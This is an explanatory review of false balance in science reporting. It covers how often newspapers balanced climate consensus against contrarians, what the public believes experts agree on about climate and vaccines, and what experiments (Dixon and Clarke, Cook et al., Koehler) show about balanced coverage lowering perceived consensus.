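# False balance in science reporting and what the public thinks experts agree on

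## What is false balance, and how common has it been?

False balance means presenting opposing positions as comparable when evidence and expert opinion strongly favour one of them. Critics mostly use the term for science news, such as a report that pairs one climate scientist with one person who denies that humans are warming the planet, or a paediatrician with a campaigner who blames vaccines for autism. Such a report can quote both people accurately and give each a fair hearing, yet still leave the audience with a wrong idea of how many experts hold each view.

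The philosopher Giulia Terzian discusses a British case in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, a climate change denier. Read refused, and a virologist took his place. Terzian points out that the question itself caused some of the harm, because opening a debate with it presupposes that the answer is still unsettled.

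Giving opposing sides equal room is fair when the dispute is real. Governments and economists disagree about how fast to cut emissions and who should pay, for example, and a story that gives them equal room describes that dispute fairly. One-sided misinformation is a different fault from false balance. A column that calls global warming a hoax and quotes nobody else argues openly for a minority view, whereas a falsely balanced report appears neutral. Reporting uncertainty that the experts themselves acknowledge, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, is not false balance either.

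False balance can be hard to identify in practice. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to describe the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as unsupported by evidence, because, it said, research had not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants. Professional health organisations condemned the change, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*. No number of studies can rule out every possibility, so the same objection could be made to almost any statement about safety. Reporters can cover the real dispute between the CDC and these organisations, but a report becomes falsely balanced if it implies that the research is similarly divided.

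### Why journalists balance

Terzian writes that balance became routine in British and American news reporting in the first half of the twentieth century, as journalism became a profession and adopted objectivity as its ideal. According to the University of Melbourne's *‘Suicide for democracy.’ What is ‘bothsidesism’*, senior figures in the American media, alarmed by the public's falling trust in the press, then funded a Commission on the Freedom of the Press. In its 1947 report, the commission held that news should consist only of factual accounts of events, statements and causes, with opinion kept separate. Under that rule, a reporter can safely write that a scientist and a critic disagree, but writing that the critic is wrong looks like opinion.

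Practical pressures also push journalists toward balance. The communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks" in 1992, because the typical journalist, even one trained in science writing, lacks the time and expertise to test a technical claim and quotes an opponent instead. Balance also protects the journalist against charges of bias, a motive the economist Jesse Shapiro has modeled formally. Broadcasters often have a legal reason as well. Mellor notes in *Debates about balance in science journalism* that regulators in many countries require them to be impartial, though the BBC and the US network NPR also have rules on giving each view its proper weight.

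People who stood to gain from public doubt about science learned to use journalists' habit of balancing opposing views. In 1998 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked plan from a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations that had met at the American Petroleum Institute. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media work. They planned to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

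### Counting balanced articles

The best-known figure for false balance comes from Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002, leaving out editorials, opinion columns and letters. From the 3,543 articles they found, they drew a random sample of 636. They coded how each article treated the human contribution to warming and, separately, what it reported about action. In a pilot test, the two coders agreed 93% of the time. In the sample, 340 articles were relevant to the human contribution, and they divided as follows.

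| Treatment of the human contribution to warming | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

Balanced articles made up 53% of the articles that discussed the causes of warming and about 28% of the whole sample.

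In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution to global warming. In every year from 1990 to 2002, the share of balanced articles was significantly out of line with the scientific position. Boykoff and Boykoff took that position mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They attribute the shift in coverage to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who began to appear in the news. The scientific position also became more certain over the period, so a balanced article misled readers less in 1990 than it would have in 2002. The IPCC called the human influence on climate "discernible" in the mid-1990s, and by 2023 it wrote that human activities had "unequivocally" caused global warming.

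Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of the 367 articles on what to do about warming balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that otherwise accepts their findings on the science, objects that they confuse scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. The choice between a voluntary scheme and a binding one depends on costs and values as well as physics, and climate scientists have no special authority on costs or values. The 78% figure, unlike the 53%, is therefore mostly not evidence of false balance in the sense used here.

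The practice was never universal. The Reuters Institute's *Disaster Averted* cites an earlier comparison that found climate scepticism widespread in British and American newspapers but virtually absent from those of Brazil, China, France and India. The practice also declined fairly soon in the United States. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the count for 2003 to 2006 and found that US papers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less so in the next two years. He found no significant divergence in British papers.

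In *Beyond False Balance* (2017), Brüggemann and Engesser analysed 936 articles from Germany, India, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States and surveyed the journalists who wrote them. They concluded that by the early 2010s the balance norm was no longer the most powerful driver of climate coverage. Denial survived in niches, among right-leaning outlets and journalists. Elsewhere, reporters often quoted contrarians to dismiss them, so counting contrarian quotations would overstate false balance.

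The largest of these counts by hand is *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (2021), by McAllister, Daly and colleagues, again including Maxwell Boykoff. They coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 2,662 articles with a discernible view on the causes of climate change, 90% gave the consensus view that humans are the main cause, 5.6% treated human and natural causes as equal, and 4.2% played down or denied the human contribution. The balanced share peaked at about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after hackers had released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and was 3.3% in 2019.

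The 5.6% and 53% figures are not precisely comparable, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the 2004 study left out, and defined their categories a little differently. But the decline is hard to doubt, because two of the original papers are in both samples. In the later one, balanced articles made up 6.9% of relevant coverage in the *New York Times* and 3.9% in the *Washington Post*. Conservative papers had the worst records, and they often published more one-sided contrarian articles than balanced ones. In Canada's *National Post*, 9% of relevant articles were balanced and 20% were one-sided and contrarian. The figures for the British *Daily Mail* and its Sunday edition were 9% and 19%. McAllister and colleagues also complain that other writers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence about the present.

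The sociologist Rachel Wetts, however, compared press releases about climate change with the coverage they received in three US newspapers, and found that releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. The papers picked up only 2.9% of the releases from groups with a scientific or technological focus, Courthouse News reported. These figures measure which groups got into the paper, but not whether the resulting articles treated the two sides as equals.

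Counts from the 2020s cover narrower material, but they show that doubt about the basic science has become rare in mainstream outlets. In *Climate delay discourses present in global mainstream television coverage* (2023), James Painter and colleagues coded 30 news programmes in five countries that covered the IPCC's 2021 report. Scepticism about the science was much less common on mainstream channels than in 2013 and 2014, Painter wrote in The Conversation's *Multi-country media analysis shows scepticism of the basic science is dying out*, though Fox News and other right-wing channels still carried it. Smeeton's *Climate science scepticism disappearing from UK newspapers* describes a comparison of 303 opinion pieces and editorials in British newspapers, which Painter also worked on. The share that questioned whether warming is happening or what the science shows fell from 20% in 2013/14 to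 5% in 2023/24, while the share that attacked climate policy was almost unchanged, at 23% and then 24%.

The dispute is now over climate policy. Carbon Brief's *UK newspaper editorial opposition to climate action overtakes support for first time* (2026) counted 98 British editorials against climate action in 2025 and 46 in favour. None of the 98 questioned that climate change exists or the science behind it, and most cited cost. Carbon Brief says the claim that net-zero goals were driving up energy costs is false, but an editorial that argues for one side is not false balance. In a chapter quoted by The Nation (2025), Boykoff and Melissa Aronczyk similarly conclude that the pairing of scientific statements with contrarian ones has tapered off, while fossil fuel companies keep their access to mainstream platforms.

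All of these counts concern climate change, so they cannot show whether coverage of vaccines followed the same course.

### What experts think and what the public thinks they think

Whether the balance in a report is false depends on the expert consensus, which is how much the relevant experts agree on a specific claim. Researchers measure it by surveying experts or by counting the positions taken in peer-reviewed papers. The result varies somewhat with who counts as an expert and how the claim is worded. For the claim that humans are causing global warming, a review of six independent studies found 90% to 100% agreement among climate scientists, and a newer study found agreement as high as 98%.

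Perceived consensus is how much a member of the public believes experts agree. Some researchers ask for a number. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, for instance, participants estimated the percentage of medical scientists who agree that vaccines are safe, on a scale from 0 to 100. Opinion polls more often offer a few verbal options, which are easier to answer but less precise.

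The latest US figures on climate come from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adults in April 2026. Only 54% thought that most scientists believe global warming is happening. Another 25% thought scientists disagreed a lot, 19% did not know enough to say, and 2% thought most scientists believe it is not happening. The 54% probably overstates the public's knowledge of the consensus, because the question is about whether warming is happening, which is an easier point than whether humans cause it. Also, a respondent who imagines a 60–40 split among scientists can still truthfully answer "most".

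The most direct figure for vaccines comes from an old Pew Research Center survey, reported by Medical Xpress (2017), in which 55% of Americans believed that almost all medical scientists agree that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe for healthy children. A further 28% thought that more than half of them agree. Among those who knew most about science in general, 80% believed that almost all agree, compared with 43% of those who knew least.

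Newer polls ask about related beliefs. In a March 2026 poll for Politico, covered in The Independent's *Nearly half of Americans hold some form of vaccine skepticism, poll finds* (2026), 46% agreed that the facts on vaccines are "still up for debate" and that enforcing their uptake is damaging. Another 39% agreed that the science is clear and that questioning it is damaging. Each option combines a view of the science with a view of policy, so some of the 46% may have chosen theirs because they dislike mandates. In a YouGov survey, 22% thought it definitely or probably true that vaccines have been shown to cause autism. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025), from the US health policy organisation KFF, describes most people as uncertain rather than firmly convinced of the false claim. These sources give no current figure for perceived consensus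 on vaccines, and the gap may have widened or narrowed since Pew's survey.

Surveys like these cannot show that balanced reporting caused the gap, since people who doubt the consensus may also choose different news. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random to see different versions of a message. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the message. Researchers often report the result as a standardised effect size, usually written *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the same change produces a larger *d* when answers are less spread out. If a message raises the average estimate of expert agreement by 5 percentage points, *d* is 0.2 where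 the standard deviation is 25 points, and about 0.44 where it is 11.4, as in the vaccine experiment with the 0–100 scale.

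## Does balanced coverage make people think experts are divided?

Most experiments have found that balanced coverage makes people think experts are divided, although in the main climate experiment perceived consensus fell by only about five percentage points. Showing that the balance itself causes this is harder, because a falsely balanced article on vaccines or climate change also contains a false claim, which might mislead readers just as much in an article that left out the opposing view.

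### The vaccine experiments

Two similar experiments dealt with the supposed link between vaccines and autism. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) reports the first, in which 327 participants were randomly assigned to read one of four news articles. One gave claims both for and against a link, another only the claims for it, a third only the claims against it, and the fourth was on an unrelated topic. Participants who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided on the question.

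Dixon and Clarke also reported that the belief that experts are divided statistically mediated the loss of certainty. Readers of the balanced article believed more strongly that experts disagree, and people who believed this were less certain about vaccines, so the belief could account for at least part of the article's effect. This pattern could arise if readers concluded that experts disagree and then became less certain themselves, but also if they came to doubt vaccines first and then assumed that some experts shared their doubts. The experiment cannot show which came first, because it randomised the article people read and not their belief about experts.

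The second experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), also by Dixon and Clarke, used the same kinds of article with 320 undergraduates and added a question about behaviour. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought experts were less certain too, and were less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children. According to a journalism review quoted in the Respectful Insolence blog post *Calling out false “balance” on vaccines and autism* (2013), they were also "far more likely" to believe in a link between vaccines and autism than students who read only that there is no link.

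That comparison does not isolate balance, because the two articles also differ in whether they contain the false claim.

| Article | Claim that vaccines cause autism | Claim that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes |
| Link only | Yes | No |
| No link only | No | Yes |
| Unrelated | No | No |

Suppose the false claim lowers readers' confidence in vaccines, the true claim raises it, and putting the two side by side has no effect of its own. Readers of the balanced article would still be less confident than readers of the no-link article, because they had also read the false claim. But they would be more confident than readers of the link-only article, who read the false claim without any reply. If the balanced article lowered confidence more than the link-only article did, that would suggest the balance itself was doing harm.

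*Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), a blog post about the 320-student experiment, reports this result. According to the post, the balanced article left students less confident in vaccine safety than the article that blamed vaccines outright, and Dixon and Clarke suggested that balance gave a stronger impression of divided or uncertain experts. If the post is right, this is the best evidence in either experiment that balance itself does harm. But the post gives no figures. A "stronger effect" might mean only that the balanced group differed significantly from a comparison group while the group whose article blamed vaccines did not, which would not show that the two groups differed from each other.

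The psychologist Derek Koehler reviews this work and reports his own experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He writes that later studies by Dixon, Clarke and others also found that balanced articles made readers perceive more disagreement and less certainty among experts. He points out, however, that the articles "differed substantially in content" and that participants had no other information to base their judgments on.

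### A balanced article about climate change

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested this for climate change in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. They recruited American adults to match the national population in gender, age and income. The final sample in their first experiment was 714 people, split into five groups of about equal size. Four groups read a mock news article in which scientists presented research showing that humans are warming the planet, and contrarian scientists then rejected it and offered other explanations. The control group read no article. Everyone estimated the level of scientific agreement on a slider from 0 to 100%.

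Three of the four groups read something else before the article. One read a consensus message describing several studies that found 97% agreement among scientists. Another read a forewarning that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about what scientists agreed on. The third read both.

| What the group read | Perceived consensus | Acceptance of human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
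|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Forewarning, then the article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Consensus message, then the article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

On its own, the balanced article lowered perceived consensus by 5.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result was barely statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.046 against the conventional threshold of 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the article had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from almost zero to about 10.5 points, so the true effect could be trivial or about twice the estimate.

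The drop looked largest among strong supporters of free markets, who already tend to be more sceptical about climate change. Cook and colleagues infer this from regression lines fitted to each group's answers. Their analysis of variance tested how free-market support changed the effects of the two preliminary messages. It left out the control group, so it could not test whether the article itself affected free-market supporters more than other people.

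Forewarned participants gave about the same estimate of scientific agreement as the control group. Among those who had also read the consensus message, the forewarning made no useful difference. No group in this experiment read the forewarning without the article, so the forewarning may have raised people's estimates of agreement whether or not a misleading article followed. It also lowered trust in contrarian scientists. That is helpful if the contrarians are wrong, but a general suspicion of dissenters would be harmful when a dissenter has a valid point. Broadcasters could also invite more speakers from the side with more evidence, a strategy described in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020).

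This experiment does not isolate the effect of balance either. Because the control group read nothing, the 5.4-point drop reflects the whole article, including the contrarians' claims, the mainstream scientists' claims and the equal treatment of the two. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the contrarians alone or an article describing them as a small minority. The result still matters to editors, because half of the article was accurate science and its readers had a less accurate idea of scientific agreement than people who had read nothing.

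### False claims without balance

The second experiment by Cook and colleagues used one-sided text rather than balanced coverage. Some of its 392 American participants read text from the website of the Global Warming Petition Project, which argues that there is no consensus because more than 31,000 people with science degrees have signed a statement rejecting human-caused climate disruption. A bachelor's degree in science is enough to sign, and over 99% of signatories have no expertise in climate science. Cook and colleagues call this the "fake experts" strategy.

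Perceived consensus averaged 54.5% in the control group and 44.5% among those who read only the petition text. The overall effect of the petition was not statistically significant, because people's reactions depended heavily on their politics. Strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate science, while people with low support became more accepting. Other participants first read a warning about fake experts, illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians. Among those who read the warning and then the petition, the average was 51.6%, and the political divide was slightly narrower than in the control group. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the first experiment, because participants in this one chose from a list of ranges instead of using a slider.

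A larger dataset shows the petition's effect more clearly. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an online experiment in which 392 people read the petition claim and 363 solved a neutral word puzzle. Adjusted for participants' initial answers, perceived consensus averaged 63.1% in the petition group and 72.4% in the puzzle group. This 9.3-point difference is larger than the one the balanced article produced. But the petition is a claim about what scientists think, so one might expect it to move perceived consensus more than an article about the causes of warming would.

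Logemann and colleagues also reanalysed a smaller experiment in which all 207 participants saw a chart of the 97% consensus, and about half of them saw the petition a week later. Perceived consensus was 82.7% among those who saw the petition and 89.6% among the rest. They call the petition group the "false balance" group, which is misleading because these participants saw the accurate message a week before the false one, and no journalist presented the two as comparable.

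Contrarian views can therefore lower perceived consensus even when presented without the consensus view. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found the same when they presented such views both alone and alongside the consensus view. This may be partly because a claim seems truer to people who have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans a series of claims about climate and weather. Fifteen minutes later, the participants rated the truth of those claims and some new ones. The main analyses covered only people who accept climate science, 47 in one experiment and 110 in the other. Seeing climate-sceptic claims once before raised their ratings of those claims by 0.48 and 0.63 points on a six-point scale, and ratings of mainstream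 claims rose by a similar amount. These ratings measure belief in particular claims, not perceived consensus, but any balanced article also exposes its readers to contrarian claims.

Exposure to false claims does not always make people think experts are divided. In *How Media Reports on COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Impact Consensus Beliefs*, 395 participants watched one of three reports, which covered conspiracy theories about COVID-19, scientific facts, or a political summit. Those who saw the conspiracy theories gave higher estimates of the consensus that the disease is serious. Perhaps the report made clear that these were conspiracy theories and gave viewers the impression that hardly any experts believed them. If so, it matters how a false claim is presented as well as whether it appears, as critics of false balance maintain.

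To isolate the effect of balance, researchers would have to show everyone the same false claim and the same reply, and vary only how much weight the article gives each. Koehler came closer than most by showing every participant a full count of the experts on each side, and only some participants a pair of opposing comments as well.

### Experiments with mixed results

*Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science* (Corbett and Durfee, 2004) reports one of the first experiments on how news stories convey scientific certainty. Corbett and Durfee gave 209 students at the University of Utah a story based on a real finding that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was getting thicker, which seems at odds with global warming. One version added a critic, a fictional government scientist who said that most of the data did not support the finding. Another added a paragraph of context about other Antarctic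 research and about scientists' agreement that humans were contributing to warming. A third version had both additions, and the control version had neither. Filler about glaciers kept the stories roughly equal in length.

The students then used a six-point scale to rate how certain global warming was according to the story. The average was 2.7 for the control story, 3.1 with the critic, 4.1 with the context and 3.7 with both. Only the context made a reliable difference. Adding the critic raised the average by 0.4 points without the context and lowered it by 0.4 with it, but neither change was significant. Corbett and Durfee write that controversy reduced perceived certainty, but these averages do not support that claim.

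The experiment does not test false balance in the usual sense either. The critic spoke for mainstream science and the new study was the outlier, so adding the critic's disagreement brought the story closer to the weight of evidence. The questions also covered only what the story conveyed, so a student could answer them correctly without changing any belief about the climate or climate scientists.

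Jensen and Hurley (2012), in *Conflicting stories about public scientific controversies*, studied disagreement between articles rather than within one. Their 242 students read about either dioxin in sewage sludge or the return of grey wolves to populated areas. Some read one article, some read two that agreed, and the rest read two that conflicted. According to Koehler, the conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one of these topics and lowered it on the other. Students who felt more uncertain rated scientists as more credible if they had read about dioxin, but less credible if they had read about wolves.

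Comparing people who read two agreeing articles with people who read two conflicting ones comes fairly close to isolating the effect of disagreement, because both groups read the same number of articles, although their content also differed. But both topics were public controversies, and conflicting articles about a real controversy are not necessarily false balance. The experiment is mainly a reason not to assume that results on vaccines and climate change hold for every scientific topic.

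In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues tested which dissenters readers take seriously. They ran three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each participant read 16 short articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else disputed it. The dissenters all had similar titles, such as professor, but some specialised in the subject and others in a different field, and some had a financial interest in the matter. In all three samples, participants trusted the first scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the dissenter lacked relevant expertise. A financial interest affected belief only among the students.

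Readers therefore pay some attention to a dissenter's credentials, but in Imundo and Rapp's experiments, contrarian views lowered perceived consensus whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The two findings are compatible because a reader could dismiss a dissenter's argument and still take it as a sign that people in the field disagree. Every article that van Antwerpen and colleagues used contained a disagreement, so their experiments did not test the effect of adding one. None of these newer experiments repeats Dixon and Clarke's four-way comparison, which would be worth repeating with a larger sample that included parents.

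### Effects on personal belief and behaviour

Perceived consensus can change while a reader's own view stays the same. In the first experiment by Cook and colleagues, the balanced article had no significant effect on acceptance of human-caused warming, support for climate policy, or trust in either group of scientists. It also didn't significantly change participants' estimate of the human contribution to climate trends, which was 47.0%, compared with 50.7% in the control group. However, all of these averages moved in the expected direction. With about 143 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.33 and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could easily have missed a small change in personal belief.

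The petition data support that reading. In the 755-person experiment, Logemann and colleagues found that the false claim also reduced belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, as well as worry and support for action. These effects were statistically significant but small. Perceived consensus fell by about 0.35 standard deviations and support for action by about 0.12. The balanced article in the experiment by Cook and colleagues also had a larger effect on perceived consensus (0.24 standard deviations) than on policy support (0.06).

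Other researchers have found clearer effects on people's own views. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which articles containing climate denial lowered acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. The effect was strongest among conservatives and absent among liberals. Logemann and colleagues describe work by Aklin and Urpelainen in which emphasising scientific disagreement, for example by saying that 80% of scientists agree rather than 98%, reduced support for environmental policies.

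The balanced articles about vaccines changed readers' own certainty as well as their view of the experts. One possible explanation is that many Americans already hold political views about climate change that a single article will not shift, whereas undergraduates may have given vaccine safety little thought. The studies also used different samples and questions, so this comparison between topics is only suggestive.

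There is even less evidence on behaviour. The undergraduates in the 320-person experiment reported only their intentions, and most of them presumably had no children. A 2026 experiment on the CDC's changed statement about autism, described in Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation*, also found lower intentions to vaccinate, but it tested wording that stressed uncertainty rather than a two-sided article. The closest evidence on actual vaccination comes from research quoted in *Tipping the scales on false balance*. After people spent five to ten minutes on an anti-vaccine website, their intentions to vaccinate fell and were still lower five months later, and parents among them had their children receive fewer vaccinations than recommended. But the website presented only one side, so this is evidence about false claims rather than balance.

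## Why do two opposing quotations blur a clear majority of experts?

Readers who know exactly how many experts are on each side shouldn't need a pair of opposing quotations to judge how far those experts agree. Koehler tested whether the quotations influence them anyway. Everyone in his experiments saw the full count, and some people also saw one comment from each side. He told these people how he had chosen the comments, so they knew the pair didn't represent the whole group. The comments still affected their answers, mostly by a small amount.

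### Film reviews

In the first three studies, the experts were film critics. Koehler took ten films released in 2013 from Metacritic, a website that scores each professional review from 0 to 100 and combines these into an overall score for the film. Critics agreed that five of the films were good, with overall scores of 82 or more. They were divided or lukewarm about the other five, which scored just below 50. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, but not its title, and estimated its overall score. Participants in the balance group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

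Koehler wanted to know how clearly each person separated the good films from the mediocre ones. Because people use rating scales differently, he measured the gap in units of the person's own spread:

discrimination = (average estimate for good films − average estimate for mediocre films) ÷ standard deviation of that person's ten estimates

Someone who gives the good films an average of 90 and the mediocre ones 54, with a standard deviation of 20, has a discrimination score of (90 − 54) ÷ 20 = 1.8. In all three studies, the balance group had lower discrimination scores than the control group, which saw only the count. The table gives the size of that difference as *d*, along with the gap in the raw estimates.

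| Study | People analysed, all groups | Effect on discrimination (*d*) | Raw gap, count only | Raw gap, count and opposing excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 0.29 | 35.4 points | 34.3 points |
| 1b | 275 | 0.35 | 33.2 points | 32.8 points |
| 1c | 281 | 0.59 | 35.1 points | 30.5 points |

The first two results were barely significant, with *p*-values of 0.048 and 0.046. The effect was larger in Study 1c, where Koehler had participants score each excerpt before scoring the film, to ensure that they read the excerpts. He suggests that balance might therefore have a stronger effect in ordinary news, where quotations attract more attention than a background remark about what most experts think.

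Studies 1a and 1b look less relevant to false balance when judged by their raw gaps than by their values of *d*. A person who moves every estimate halfway toward 50 keeps the same discrimination score (*d*), because the gap and the standard deviation both halve. In these two studies the raw gap shrank by only 1.1 and 0.4 points, so the lower scores probably reflect less consistent estimates within each group of films. That could happen because some hostile excerpts were harsher than others. The good films lost much of their lead only in Study 1c, where their average estimate fell from 88.9 to 84.0.

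Koehler also left out participants whose discrimination score was below 1. If the excerpts pushed more people below that cutoff, the published results understate the effect, but he does not say how many people he excluded from each group.

At the end of Study 1c, participants rated how much the critics had generally agreed with one another. The balance group's average was about 1.1 standard deviations lower than the control group's, by far the largest difference in any of the studies. But the balance group had just read ten pairs of reviews that Koehler had picked from opposite extremes. One of the two questions asked whether the reviews of a film "often disagreed with one another", and the balance group could truthfully have said yes about the excerpts they had read.

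### The economists

Koehler tested false balance more directly in Study 2. He used answers from a panel of economists at leading US universities whom the University of Chicago's business school polls on policy questions. He chose two statements that most of the panel accepted and two that divided it. Each participant saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. The balance group also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler analysed the answers of 393 people.

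| Statement, in short | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random experts share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
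| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Two experts share an opinion if both agree with the statement, both are uncertain or both disagree. For the carbon tax, the probability that two randomly chosen experts share an opinion is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.87. For the minimum wage, it is 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36², or about 0.35. The true figures are slightly lower for a small panel, because the same person cannot be chosen twice.

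Koehler asked participants to estimate this probability, rate the experts' agreement on a seven-point scale, and predict how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. Scaling up the panel's answers would give about 19 of 20 for the carbon tax and 8 of 20 for the minimum wage. All three questions were about what experts believe rather than whether the policy is good, so the arguments in the comments should have made no difference.

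On the three measures combined, people who read the comments distinguished less sharply between high- and low-consensus statements. The comments lowered perceived agreement on the high-consensus statements but had little effect on the low-consensus ones. This difference was statistically significant but explained only about 3% of the variation in answers left after accounting for the other factors.

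The comments also made people less willing to say that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before rather than after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement, so an editor could not count on solving the problem by moving the figures to the top.

Taken separately, the seven-point rating and the random-pair question showed a significant effect, but the forecast for 20 economists, which participants could answer most directly from the percentages, did not (*p* = 0.107). Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, found a similar pattern in judgments of vaccine risk. They gave 277 students a statistic on how often a vaccine against a fictional disease caused adverse events, followed by 20 personal stories from an internet forum. The statistic was either 5% or 40%, and so was the share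 of stories that reported an adverse event.

Students who gave the risk as a percentage relied mostly on the statistic. Its standardised coefficient, a measure of how strongly it predicted their answers, was 0.81, against 0.15 for the stories. Students who marked the risk on a line without numbers gave the stories more weight than the statistic, at 0.43 against 0.29. Opposing quotations may likewise leave readers able to repeat how many experts agree but less impressed by the number. If so, a survey with only a percentage question would miss part of the harm.

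The dissenting comments in Study 2 were fairly mild. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares conceded that the policy was probably good, and the one who disagreed about the carbon tax complained that both approaches were ineffective. A more forceful dissenter might have had a larger effect. But with only two high-consensus statements, the result could also be partly due to these particular comments.

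### Four possible explanations

Koehler proposes four psychological mechanisms that could explain the effect, and more than one of them could contribute. He designed the studies to test whether the effect exists, not to identify its cause.

People may not account for how comments are selected. In an older experiment that Koehler cites, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even when they knew the researchers had chosen him for his unusual cruelty. In the carbon tax case, two economists drawn at random would include one supporter and one opponent only about 4% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.02), compared with 27% for the minimum wage. Koehler showed such a pair every time, so their disagreement was no evidence of how common each view was, but participants may have treated the two comments as if they were partly a random sample.

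Another possibility is that the two comments lead readers to divide the experts into two camps and then drift toward an even split. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), a newspaper article by Koehler of the University of Waterloo, describes this as picturing one person on either side. An even split would make the answer to the random-pair question 50%, so a reader who mixed that picture with the real percentages would answer too low for the carbon tax, where the correct figure is 87%, and too high for the minimum wage, where it is 35%. A reader who instead treated the clashing comments as a sample of experts would have no reason to raise the minimum-wage figure. The random-pair averages could help distinguish these two explanations, but Koehler does not report them separately.

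The contradiction might also make people feel generally uncertain, and uncertain people tend to give less extreme answers. In earlier research by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, people who saw arguments from both sides of a legal case made more accurate but less confident predictions than people who saw only one side.

The fourth mechanism is dilution, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information. Even if the two comments cancel each other out, a reader might average them in with the count and reach a less extreme judgment. In Study 1b, an extra group read two excerpts from typical reviews instead of the two extremes. These excerpts did not clash, and they did not reduce discrimination as much as the opposing ones. Koehler therefore considers dilution less likely than the other mechanisms.

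That is weak evidence against dilution. The group's discrimination score fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, and the same was true in Study 1c. An excerpt from a typical review is also a fairly good guide to a film's overall score, so it is not useless information. Study 2 had no comparable group, so its results could be partly due to the extra text, whatever its content. A better test would add comments irrelevant to the question, such as economists describing their own research interests.

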